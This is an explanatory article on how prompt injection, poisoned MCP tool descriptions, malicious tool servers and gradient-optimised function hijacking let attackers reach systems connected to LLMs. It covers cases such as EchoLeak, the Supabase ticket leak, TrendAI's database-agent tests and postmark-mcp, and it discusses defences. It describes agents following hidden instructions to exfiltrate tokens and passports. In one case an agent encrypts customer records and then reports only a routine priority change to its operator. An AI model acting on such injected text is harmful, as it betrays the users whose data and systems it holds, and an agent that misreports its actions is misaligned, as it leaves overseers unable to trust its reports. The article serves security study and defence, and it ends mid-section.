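# Backdoor access to LLM-integrated systems through API calls and malicious code auto-completion

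## How a language model becomes a way into other systems

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces likely next words for a given text, and on its own it can do nothing else. Developers now connect these models to mailboxes, customer databases, web browsers and code editors. Software in which a model reads outside content and can act on other programs or data is called an LLM-integrated system. People buy these systems for that ability, but it also means that someone who controls part of what the model reads may gain some control over the connected software, possibly without stealing a password or finding a bug in the mailbox or database.

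An attacker who influences a language model can reach other systems mainly through tool calls and code completion. In a tool call, the model names a function and its arguments, and the surrounding program executes it. In code completion, an editor suggests the next lines of a program based on the code around the cursor, and those lines later run as part of the program.

### Tool calls

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer first writes a schema, a machine-readable description of a function that gives its name, a sentence on when to use it, and its inputs, here a place and a unit of temperature. The application sends this schema along with the user's question. OpenAI's software puts the schema into the system message, which carries the developer's own instructions. The schema thus becomes part of the model's context,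 which is all the text the model uses to predict its next word.

If the question calls for the tool, the model outputs a short structured record instead of an answer. The record contains the function's name, its arguments in JSON (a common format for labelled data) and an identifier. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code in the application reads the record, runs the named function, and adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier. The application then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. Anthropic describes this as a loop that continues as long as the model keeps requesting tools. For a few tools, such as web search, the provider's servers run the loop and may perform several searches before the developer's application receives anything.

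The record has no field for where the request came from. A call to issue a refund looks the same whether the customer's question or a sentence buried in somebody's email prompted it, and the application normally runs it with its own credentials either way. The result of each call also goes back into the context. A weather function returns a temperature, but a function that reads mail or fetches web pages returns text that a stranger wrote, and the model's next call depends on that text. The same holds for tools that connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

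How much an attacker can do with a hijacked call depends on how the developer defined the function. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments their code already has. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should get the order number from the code, not the model. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it also helps with security because an attacker who steers the model's output can't choose an argument that the model doesn't write.

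### Code completion

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, is an example of the other route. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the feature, the software gathers the code around the cursor as the developer types, adds snippets from other open tabs, and sends it all to a model. An older guide, Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, also lists neighbouring or related files in the project, file paths and the address of the repository (the project's shared store of code). The software selects each piece, and some may come from code that the developer downloaded and has never read.

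The model's suggestion then passes through filters, including a check for obvious bugs and common security holes, and appears in the editor in a distinct style. It enters the file only if the developer accepts it. Once the developer saves the file, a build process combines the code with the rest of the program, and it runs with the program's permissions, which in a web shop might include reading the customer database. A person therefore has to approve the code before it can take effect, a step that tool calling doesn't guarantee. But this check happens early, covers a few lines at a time, and can amount to one keypress. GitHub tells users to review and test what they accept.

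A comment is a note in the code for human readers. The computer skips it when the program runs, but a completion model uses it as input. GitHub recommends using comments to steer Copilot's suggestions. For example, a comment asking for recursion changes the kind of algorithm that Copilot proposes. A comment written by someone other than the developer could steer the suggestions in the same way.

Newer products such as coding agents combine the two routes. These model-driven assistants can read and edit files, run commands and install software, so they write code and also make the tool calls that run it.

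### Why the model has no boundary between data and instructions

Prompt injection uses text to make a model depart from its owner's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that such a user may manipulate an agent's tool use and API calls (requests from one program to another), and even make the system behind the agent run the attacker's database queries. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. This attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to write to a web page, shared document or inbox that the model will read.

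David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model treats that line as an instruction, although the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

SQL injection exploits a similar confusion between data and instructions. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a query and runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the user's values separately, so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that the comparison is misleading because a model offers no place to apply such a fix. A model only takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words)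 and predicts the next one.

Providers use special markers, called role tags, to show which text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and training teaches the model to give some roles precedence. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activations to see whether these tags determine how models represent the text's role. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell the tags apart from the activations. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in which every line, including the model's own reasoning, carried the user tag. The reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, which showed that the style of the text had overridden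 its label.

The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that injections succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These rates come from the two ends of a laboratory sample, so neither should be expected in ordinary use. They do support the explanation that a command in a web page works when it sounds like a user. A model may still refuse such a command because it resembles attacks from its training, but this resistance is brittle because an attacker may find a new phrasing that gets past it.

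It is unclear whether anyone will ever build a firm boundary into a model, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that delimiters and role labels create no hard boundary today, but treats stronger separation as a research programme, with candidates such as typed regions of context or an outside policy engine that decides which content may authorise an action. The two views partly overlap, because such a policy engine sits outside the model and David C also recommends constraining the system from outside.

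### The confused deputy

A language model's mistakes, such as misreading a web page, become dangerous rather than just annoying when the model has permissions in other systems. Computer security has called this the confused deputy problem since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. A user asked the compiler to send its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user didn't, and the billing data was lost.

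A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy stressed that the code for the debugging output was correct when written. It became wrong when the compiler received a second source of authority and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate capability for each file, a sort of key that identifies the file and grants the right to write to it.

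An LLM-integrated system is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds the permissions of the user or the company but takes in text from people who lack them. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each its own permissions. A model has no such separate pieces, because a single process turns the whole context, including both the owner's words and the stranger's, into the next tool call.

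David C concludes that a designer should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and treat that as the worst case. The actual harm may be smaller, since an injection may fail or achieve only part of what the attacker wanted, but this approach puts the emphasis on permissions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents with broad or long-lasting access, which violates the principle of least privilege, that each component should have only the permissions its task needs.

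### Two meanings of "backdoor"

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system," according to NIST's glossary. Backdoor access in this sense bypasses the system's normal authorisation. A confused deputy can provide such access even though nobody built it for that purpose.

In machine learning, a model backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. According to NIST, an attacker might plant one through data poisoning (adding chosen examples to the training data) or by publishing a ready-made model that already contains it. Some model backdoors survive when a later user retrains the model for a new purpose.

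Backdoor access to a system and a backdoor in a model can each exist without the other. An attacker can gain backdoor access through a normal model by sending it an email. A backdoor in a chatbot that has no tools lets the attacker make it produce bad text but doesn't give access to anything. The two combine when a poisoned completion model suggests vulnerable code, a developer accepts it, and the attacker later uses the vulnerability to break in.

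### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and wrote that models integrated into a system's infrastructure "could constitute backdoors for attackers". They listed several forms the intrusion might take, none of which involved tampering with a model's training: making API calls, copying the injected text into the model's memory so that it outlasts the session, causing malicious code completions, and fetching new instructions from the attacker's server.

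Their best-known target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page on screen from a sidebar in the Edge browser. The researchers opened web pages stored on their own machine, with instructions in parts that a browser doesn't display. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, moved on to personal questions, obtained a name and then pressed the user to click a link made from it. The hidden text set only the goal, and the model generated the flattery and the cover story. Bing Chat cut off users who typed well-known rule-breaking prompts, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a page. The filters apparently checked only the conversation, not what the model read elsewhere.

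These attacks manipulated the user, because Bing Chat could do little besides search. To show intrusion into connected software, Greshake and colleagues built their own test applications on GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a small memory. In the remote-control test, a model already compromised by an injection fetched new commands from a mock attacker's server and followed them, in this case by talking like a pirate. In the persistence test, the model stored part of the injected text in its memory. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, which compromised it again. In a third test, an email assistant read a hostile message and forwarded it to the user's contacts. All the data and servers were mock-ups, so the tests showed that a model would issue the calls, but not what a real company's other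 safeguards would have caught.

Code completion gave the weakest result. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in a comment inside a software package and opened the package in an editor running GitHub Copilot. The comment could change Copilot's suggestions while it stayed in the context. But the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker inside larger applications. A sceptic could object that anyone who installs a hostile package has already let the attacker run code. They answered that automated tests can't detect this kind of comment, so only a person reading the code would find it.

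The paper did not measure success rates. It reports that its prompts often worked on the first attempt, but leaves how often an attack would succeed against real users to later work.

The code route was the weakest in 2023, but it has become much more serious because assistants now act on what they read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a flaw, documented by Maloyan and colleagues, in which hostile text in a project's files led GitHub Copilot's agent to run arbitrary commands during routine work, without a developer having to accept a suggestion. Attackers have also moved beyond planted instructions. *CodeSentinel* (2026), a paper on a defence, lists seven attacks through code context from 2025 alone. Some consist only of code rewritten without changing its meaning, so a search for suspicious comments would miss them.

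Attackers also use indirect injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that same month. One way was poisoned memory, the weakness that the 2023 persistence test had demonstrated using a pirate accent.

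### The chain from input to effect

For an attack of this sort to succeed, four things have to be in place:

1. An entry point. The attacker can put text or code somewhere the system will take it in.
2. A component that accepts the input. This is often the model, but it may be a program around the model, or a developer who approves a suggestion.
3. Authority to act. The accepting component holds permissions that the attacker lacks.
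4. An effect on a connected system. The component uses those permissions to change, run or reveal something.

In the 2023 email test, the attack arrived in an incoming message, and the model followed it. The model had the authority to read the address book and send mail, so the attack could send new messages to the user's contacts. The Copilot attack was unreliable at the second step, getting the model to follow the input, because the comment often failed to change the model's output and a developer still had to approve the result. Bing Chat readily followed the input but had little authority, so the attacker had to persuade the user to carry out the remaining steps.

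*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a narrower test that many developers know. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. This describes data theft well, but it doesn't cover an agent that deletes records or adds a vulnerable line to a program, because neither action needs private data or a channel back to the attacker. The four links cover those cases, and an attack fails if any one of them is missing. The second link is the hardest to remove because nobody can yet guarantee what a model will accept, so David C recommends that designers focus on fixed, non-LLM limits on what the system may do.

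## Assistants connected to company databases and internal APIs

A company's assistant usually has wider permissions than the people who talk to it. A support chatbot may serve a hundred thousand customers, and the easiest way to build one is to give it a single login that can read all their records. The assistant can then give one customer's data to another, even if every tool it calls works as documented. This can happen because a customer asks for the data, or because somebody has left instructions in a record that the assistant later reads.

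### Customer A asks for customer B's order

An online shop's support assistant might look up orders with a function that takes a customer number and returns that customer's name, address and recent purchases. The application runs the function through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, which can read every customer's record.

Customer A signs in to the shop's website. The web server checks A's password and opens a session by recording that this browser belongs to A and giving the browser a secret identifier to send with each later request. A asks where a parcel is. The model outputs a call to the lookup function with A's customer number, the application runs it, and the model turns the result into a sentence about a delivery on Thursday.

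Then A asks about B's order and gives B's customer number, perhaps adding that B is A's mother and is in hospital. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, it outputs a call identical to the previous one except for the customer number.

A backend that doesn't check the model's arguments passes that number straight to the database. The database checks only whether the service account may read B's record, which it may, so A gets B's address and purchases. No code in this system checks whether the person asking is the customer whose record is requested. The developer can add a line to the system message telling the assistant to discuss only the customer's own orders, and the model will probably comply most of the time, but A can try again with a different story.

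A backend that checks authorisation takes A's identity from the session. The session identifier goes from A's browser to the server without passing through the model, so nothing A types into the chat can alter it. Before running the call, ordinary code compares the customer number in the arguments with the one in the session and returns an error because they differ. The developer can also delete the argument and let the code fill in A's number, as OpenAI advises for values the code already has.

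If A has several orders, the model still has to supply an order number. The query should then match only an order that has this number and belongs to A, so that B's order number returns nothing. The error message should be the same whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, because otherwise A could work out which order numbers are real. Even if A fools the model completely, these checks limit A to what the shop's own order page would show.

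Every function needs such a check, including the ones that cancel an order or change an address, and a programmer may forget one. Some databases can enforce the rule themselves. PostgreSQL, for example, offers row-level security, which limits the rows that a role (a database identity with its own permissions) can read or change. The application passes the user's identity to the database, and a query for all orders during A's session then returns only A's orders.

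Long before language models, web programmers made the mistake of not checking whether a user was allowed to see the data they requested, so a customer could change a number in a page's address and see somebody else's invoice. Developers can easily repeat this mistake with an assistant because the model's output arrives inside the company's own software and looks like it came from trusted code. PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy* describes the same fault in MCP servers. A server holds one broad credential and doesn't pass on which user a request is for, so one user's agent ends up reading another user's data.

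AppSec Labs' *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API* describes a fault that security testers found in a client's working system. The client had connected a support chatbot directly to its internal APIs and let the model write whole web requests, with no access control in between. Without hiding anything or pretending to be anyone else, a tester asked in one message for their own account details and the full list of users. The model produced a request for each, and the server carried out both, even though the second was meant only for administrators.

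AppSec Labs then named an address in the company's payments system, and the server tried to fetch data from there too. AppSec Labs also describes a hypothetical attacker gaining full control of the client's cloud account within minutes, but the test showed only that other users' data was exposed and that the server attempted the payments request. The assessment was authorised and tested a real product. AppSec Labs reports no criminal use, and it doesn't name the client or describe a fix.

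### The hostile support ticket

A session check works when the attacker makes the request. In the indirect version of the attack, the attacker writes a support ticket and waits for an employee's assistant to read it. The session then belongs to the employee, who is allowed to see the data, so the check passes.

The AI security company General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and offers an MCP server that lets coding agents query them. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who could do what in the test database:

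- The customer used a public form. Row-level security restricted this role to creating the customer's own ticket and messages.
- The human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables.
- The developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent connected through a special service role that bypasses row-level security by design and can run any query on any table.

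The attacker filed a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When the developer later asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions and followed them. It copied private data into the ticket's thread, where the attacker could read it through the ordinary support page. According to Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, the data included secret API tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. The agent had access to the whole database, so an attacker could have taken more than the tokens.

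The same ticket was harmless when the support worker opened it, because that person had no access to the tokens. It became dangerous only because someone with far more access used an agent for a routine chore. Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

General Analysis used a database set up for the purpose, so no real customer lost anything. Supabase's staff replied publicly that they were working on finer permissions, which would let an owner choose which services a model could reach and whether it could write to them. They also promised clearer warnings and some detection of injected prompts, though they conceded that detection would be imperfect. They complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process. Supabase's longer post that September, *Defense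 in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), classifies the attack as stored prompt injection.

### Trend Micro's three database agents

A read-only connection would have blocked the last step of the Supabase attack, which used a write to get the tokens out of the database. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published in 2026 by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, describes tests of three attacks on agents connected to databases. One of these attacks got around a read-only connection. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park calls their common pattern "return-to-tool", meaning that the attacker's text makes an agent use its own approved tools against the person or company it works for.

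**Stolen tokens.** The researchers built an agent that read support tickets and answered customers in a comment thread. Its account could also read a table of login tokens and API keys. The agent reached PostgreSQL through an MCP server based on Anthropic's reference code, which was supposed to allow only reading. The server ran the agent's query inside a read-only transaction (a group of database commands that succeed or fail together). But it sent the query as one plain string, and PostgreSQL accepts several commands in such a string, so a query could close the read-only transaction and then write to the database.

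The malicious ticket read like an internal procedure. The agent needed two tool calls, one to fetch every token and one to bypass the restriction and copy the tokens into the ticket's comments. The attacker could then read the tokens just by opening the ticket.

Datadog Security Labs had published this flaw in August 2025 and advised against using the server in production. Its developers had already deprecated it. Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, still offered a copy with the flaw when TrendAI reported it on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the problem two days later and then removed the copy, which people had downloaded more than 100,000 times. Park infers from that number that at many companies a single ticket could have led to a breach, although the number doesn't measure how many copies served an agent that read strangers' text. TrendAI doesn't report any victims.

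The write flaw may also matter less than it seems, because an agent that answers customers needs permission to post replies, and an ordinary reply could have carried the tokens just as well. The simpler remedy in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* is to deny the agent access to the token table, which it doesn't need for sorting tickets.

**Encrypted customer records.** Another test had OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, prioritize new tickets on a schedule without supervision. This agent had ordinary write access. A ticket submitted through the public form made it enable the database's built-in encryption functions and encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. The agent then set the ticket's priority as usual and reported only that to the operator. At a real company, this would have stopped customers from logging in by email or resetting their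 passwords.

The attacker never obtained a password or installed any malware, so an antivirus program would have had nothing to find. The database log would have shown the agent's account doing the damage. That log could also have helped with recovery, because PostgreSQL's record of changes may let an investigator find the passphrase. Hosted database services typically keep these records for several days. A company running its own PostgreSQL may lose them within minutes or hours, since archiving is off by default.

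TrendAI needed seven versions of the ticket before one worked reliably, and used ChatGPT to help write them. The attack then succeeded with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. All six were at least several months old when TrendAI published the work, and it reported no success rate for any of them, so it is hard to estimate how often a model from late 2026 would comply. TrendAI expects newer models to refuse particular wordings but not to prevent this class of attack entirely.

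TrendAI uses this case to argue that ordinary role-based permissions aren't enough, because the agent was authorised to update the column it encrypted. That is true of the system the researchers built, but they gave the agent permissions it didn't need for setting ticket priorities, such as editing the customer table and installing database functions. One of TrendAI's own suggested remedies, an account that can change only the priority column, would have stopped this attack.

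**Leaked passports.** Narrowing an agent's permissions is harder when its job requires access to the sensitive table. The remaining test copied a system banks use to check new customers' identities. A customer uploads a photo of a passport, and software converts the image into text. An agent (Claude Code in this test, Anthropic's coding agent) picks out the name, document number and other fields, saves them in a database, and shows them to the customer for confirmation.

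The researchers hid instructions in the passport image. The agent read in the converted text that the record was incomplete and needed details from other recent passports. It looked these up and saved them in a field of the attacker's record, and the confirmation page displayed them. The researchers did not name a tool in the text, because the agent could work out which one to use.

As a customer, the attacker could only upload a document and view one record, but the agent could read and write the entire database. TrendAI identifies this gap in privileges, more than the injection itself, as the root cause. The missing check is the one from the order example. TrendAI explains that if row-level security had limited the agent to the current customer's session, the same query would have returned only the attacker's own passport, regardless of the hidden instructions. SQLite, the small database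 used in this test, has no such feature, so the surrounding program would have to enforce the limit.

To see how widely the attack worked, the researchers generated 200 different injected texts and tried each on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. This matters if an attacker can upload as many passports as they like, but it isn't an attack success rate, because a single partial leak in hundreds of runs would be enough for a vendor to be counted.

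TrendAI ran all three attacks on systems it had built. It reports only one vendor response, Docker's removal of the flawed server. The other two attacks didn't depend on a bug that a vendor could patch.

### EchoLeak: data leaving without a click

Researchers at Aim Labs found a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies were already using to answer employees' questions from their email and company documents. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context. Those passages can include an outsider's email, even if the employee has never opened it.

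In the attack Aim Labs called EchoLeak, an outside attacker sends an employee one email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the search brings the email into the context along with internal material. The instructions make the model put some of that material into a web address on the attacker's server. When a program requests the address, the attacker can read the data in it.

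Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had already seen this method in a dozen products, but in those cases the user had to click a link. EchoLeak instead used an image, which software normally fetches as soon as it displays the page, so the data left without the employee doing anything beyond using Copilot.

Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses to get through Microsoft's defences. It got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to spot injected prompts, then past software that removed suspicious links. Each defence could stop simpler attacks, but the attacker needed only one combination of bypasses that worked.

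Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, so it retrieved only documents the employee could legitimately open, and better authorisation checks in the document store would not have helped. The failure came after retrieval, when text from a stranger could control where the answer was sent. The attacker could reach only what was in Copilot's context, though in an office that could include contracts or private messages.

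According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a fix in May. The researchers published their findings on 11 June. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that customers didn't have to take any action.

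The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the product was in commercial use, not that actual victims were attacked. The Hacker News found no evidence of malicious exploitation, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed user data.

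### Hidden text in a pull request

A more recent finding involves software developers, whose accounts often have access to many projects. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing work on it. To change a project, a developer opens a pull request with the proposed code and a description, and a colleague reviews it. Many reviewers now ask a coding agent to read the request first.

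On 21 July 2026, Manifold Security showed that an attacker could put instructions in a pull request description, inside a comment that a browser doesn't display but an agent still reads. The reviewer sees a small, tidy change, but the agent is also told to collect data from other projects and can do so with the reviewer's permissions. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, stresses this use of the developer's access. The attacker needs permission to submit a pull request to only one project, but may get data from any project the reviewer can open. On a private project, usually only an employee, a contractor or someone with a stolen account would have that permission.

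Microsoft had a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. But Microsoft applied it unevenly, and *Invisible Ink* (2026) says the hidden comment came through the one channel the company had overlooked. Closing that gap should make this particular attack less reliable, but the agent would still have the same access, and the experiments on role tags found that models don't always treat a passage according to its label. Limiting the agent's credentials to the project under review would reduce the possible loss even if the model followed the hidden text.

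Manifold confirmed the whole attack chain with two agents, Copilot CLI from Microsoft-owned GitHub and Claude Code from Anthropic. This was a proof of concept, with no reported victims. Microsoft had assessed the report but had not released a fix when Manifold published it.

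## Tool servers that deceive the model: postmark-mcp and poisoned tool descriptions

In the attacks on support desks and pull requests, an outsider supplied the hostile text, but the tools were not malicious. An attacker can also supply the tool. Anyone can write and publish a tool server, and whoever installs it runs the author's code and lets the author's text into the model's context.

### What the server's author controls

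MCP divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a code editor with an agent. It runs one client for each server, and the client carries messages between the host and that server. The server provides the tools. It may run on the user's machine, where the host starts it and communicates with it directly, or on a remote computer that the client reaches over the web.

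The client first asks the server for its list of tools. According to the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), each entry has a name, a description and an input schema. The usual tool-calling loop follows, except that the client passes each call to the server, which runs its own code and returns the result. A server may change its list later and notify the client.

| Part of the exchange | Who writes it | Does the model read it? |
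|---|---|---|
| Name, description and input schema | The server's author | Yes, usually before any call |
| Arguments of the call | The model | Yes |
| Code that carries out the call | The server's author | Normally not |
| Result of the call | The server | Yes, before its next step |

A dishonest author can leave some of what a tool's code does out of its description, and the model has no way to notice. The author can also keep the code harmless and put instructions for the model in the tool's description or results.

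### The postmark-mcp theft

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Its official MCP server, available on GitHub, lets an assistant send messages, use templates and track campaigns. In September 2025 an outside developer copied the server's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages.

According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the copy gained trust because its developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and because the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. The package's borrowed name probably helped too. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address belonging to the developer.

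Suppose a user of that version asked an assistant to send an invoice. The model would write a correct call with the customer's address and the message text. The server would add the hidden recipient and send the email through the user's own Postmark account. The assistant would then receive accurate confirmation that the email had been sent.

The line added to postmark-mcp made the server copy the emails after the model had finished writing the call, so a more careful model or a filter for injected instructions would have made no difference. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the line as telling agents to copy the emails, but the agents did not decide to copy them.

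The developer received whatever users sent through the server, but not the rest of their mailboxes. Koi says these emails likely included password resets, invoices and internal memos. A password reset is especially useful to a thief, who may be able to take over the account by opening the link in time.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the line responsible. They contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, then added an entry for it, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. The deletion didn't affect installed copies, which could keep forwarding email until somebody uninstalled them. Koi advised users to replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

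The estimates of how much email the developer collected are weak. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as one organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. This gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day, which Koi calls a "guestimate". Only the download count was measured, and it isn't a count of users, since automated systems also download packages.

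Paubox reports 1,643 total downloads, which must include any downloads of the harmless versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the case is a poor example of the pattern Koi warns about, in which a tool turns malicious after months of good service. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* acknowledges that the scope is unknown and may have been smaller. Koi doesn't identify any victims, so the number of people harmed is much less certain than the existence of the malicious line.

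### A description that steers other tools

In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it called tool poisoning, which needs no malicious code. The attacker instead writes instructions into a tool's description. *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues, 2026) explains that these instructions could make a model fetch configuration data or the user's private SSH keys, the files a developer uses to log in to other machines.

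An attacker could write a description for a weather tool that instructs a coding agent to include the contents of a key file as an extra argument. The weather server can't read the user's files, but the agent has its own tool for reading them. If the agent complies, it reads the key, copies it into the argument and calls the weather tool. The attacker then finds the key in the requests the server received. The server's code may only return a temperature, so someone who reviews only the code would find nothing wrong.

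The weather tool may not need to run, because its description enters the context as soon as the host loads it and can influence how the model uses an email tool from another company. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the full set of tools in a session and can't be judged one server at a time.

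### Tests on small open models

Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026), in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, measured how often such instructions work on four small models that anyone can download. They used 172 requests, each with several available tools and one correct call. They counted an attack as successful if the model called an extra function that had a bland name and contained code to delete a database table.

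They placed the instructions in the user's message, in the description of every tool, or in both the descriptions and the tools' code, which these models could read. The last three columns of the table give the attack success rates.

| Model | Correct calls with no attack | User's message | Descriptions | Descriptions and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 58% | 23% | 2% |
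| Granite 3.2 8B | 84% | 56% | 12% | 1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 78% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

IBM's Granite 3.3 ignored injected instructions every time they appeared in the user's message but followed them about half the time when they appeared in tool descriptions, where it did much worse than its predecessor, Granite 3.2. A test that puts hostile text only in the user's message would have missed this.

The rates don't carry over to large commercial models. The setup also favored the attacker, who could change every description in the list, whereas the author of one malicious server can normally write only the descriptions for that server.

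Of the eight defences that Dolcetti and colleagues tried, rewriting the tool descriptions worked best against poisoning. A second model read each tool's code and wrote a new description from it to replace the original. This cut the success rate of both description attacks to zero. But it requires access to the code, which the operator of a remote server doesn't have to share.

Another defence added a cryptographic tag to the name of each approved tool and rejected calls without one. It caught every call to the malicious function, although Llama 3.2 had trouble copying the tags and so failed on legitimate calls too. The tag shows that someone approved the tool, so it wouldn't have helped a company that had approved postmark-mcp before version 1.0.16.

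The researchers also used a guard model, a second model that checks for attacks. It flagged all the poisoned tools, but also a great many safe ones.

### Function hijacking

A poisoned description doesn't have to contain a readable instruction. Belkhiter and colleagues gave their attacker control over the description of a single function and asked whether it could make a model choose that function for unrelated requests. They added a string of tokens to the description and let an algorithm alter the string step by step to reduce this loss:

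L = −log P(y | x)

Here x is everything the model receives, including the altered description and the user's request, and y is the start of a call to the attacker's function. P(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x, so a lower loss means the attacker's call is more likely. To find one string that works for many requests, the researchers minimised the total loss over a batch of requests.

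The attack only had to make the model output the function's name, because a model that has begun a call will usually fill in the arguments itself. Some of the models write out their reasoning before choosing a tool. For these, the target output also included an empty reasoning block, so a successful attack made the model skip the step in which it might have noticed the mismatch.

Belkhiter and colleagues tested five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They took requests from the benchmark Dolcetti and colleagues used, each with two to four functions to choose from. A string made for a single request succeeded 70% to 100% of the time. Strings made for a batch of requests succeeded on 62.5% to 81.9% of new requests across four models. In one example, the model responded to a request to list the channels in Slack, a workplace chat program,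 by calling the function for posting a message.

The success rate fell to between 11.2% and 27.6% when the researchers used a string on a model it wasn't made for. Making a string requires the model's internal parameters, which companies don't release for closed models, so someone attacking a closed model would have to make the string on an open model and hope it works on the closed one. Hijacking also doesn't change what the chosen function can do, so if the attacker's function can only report the weather, the user just gets a weather report they didn't ask for.

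### Six coding agents, before and after redesign

Coding agents are a more serious target because they can run commands. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They later repeated the tests on newer releases for the version that went to ISSTA 2026, a software testing conference.

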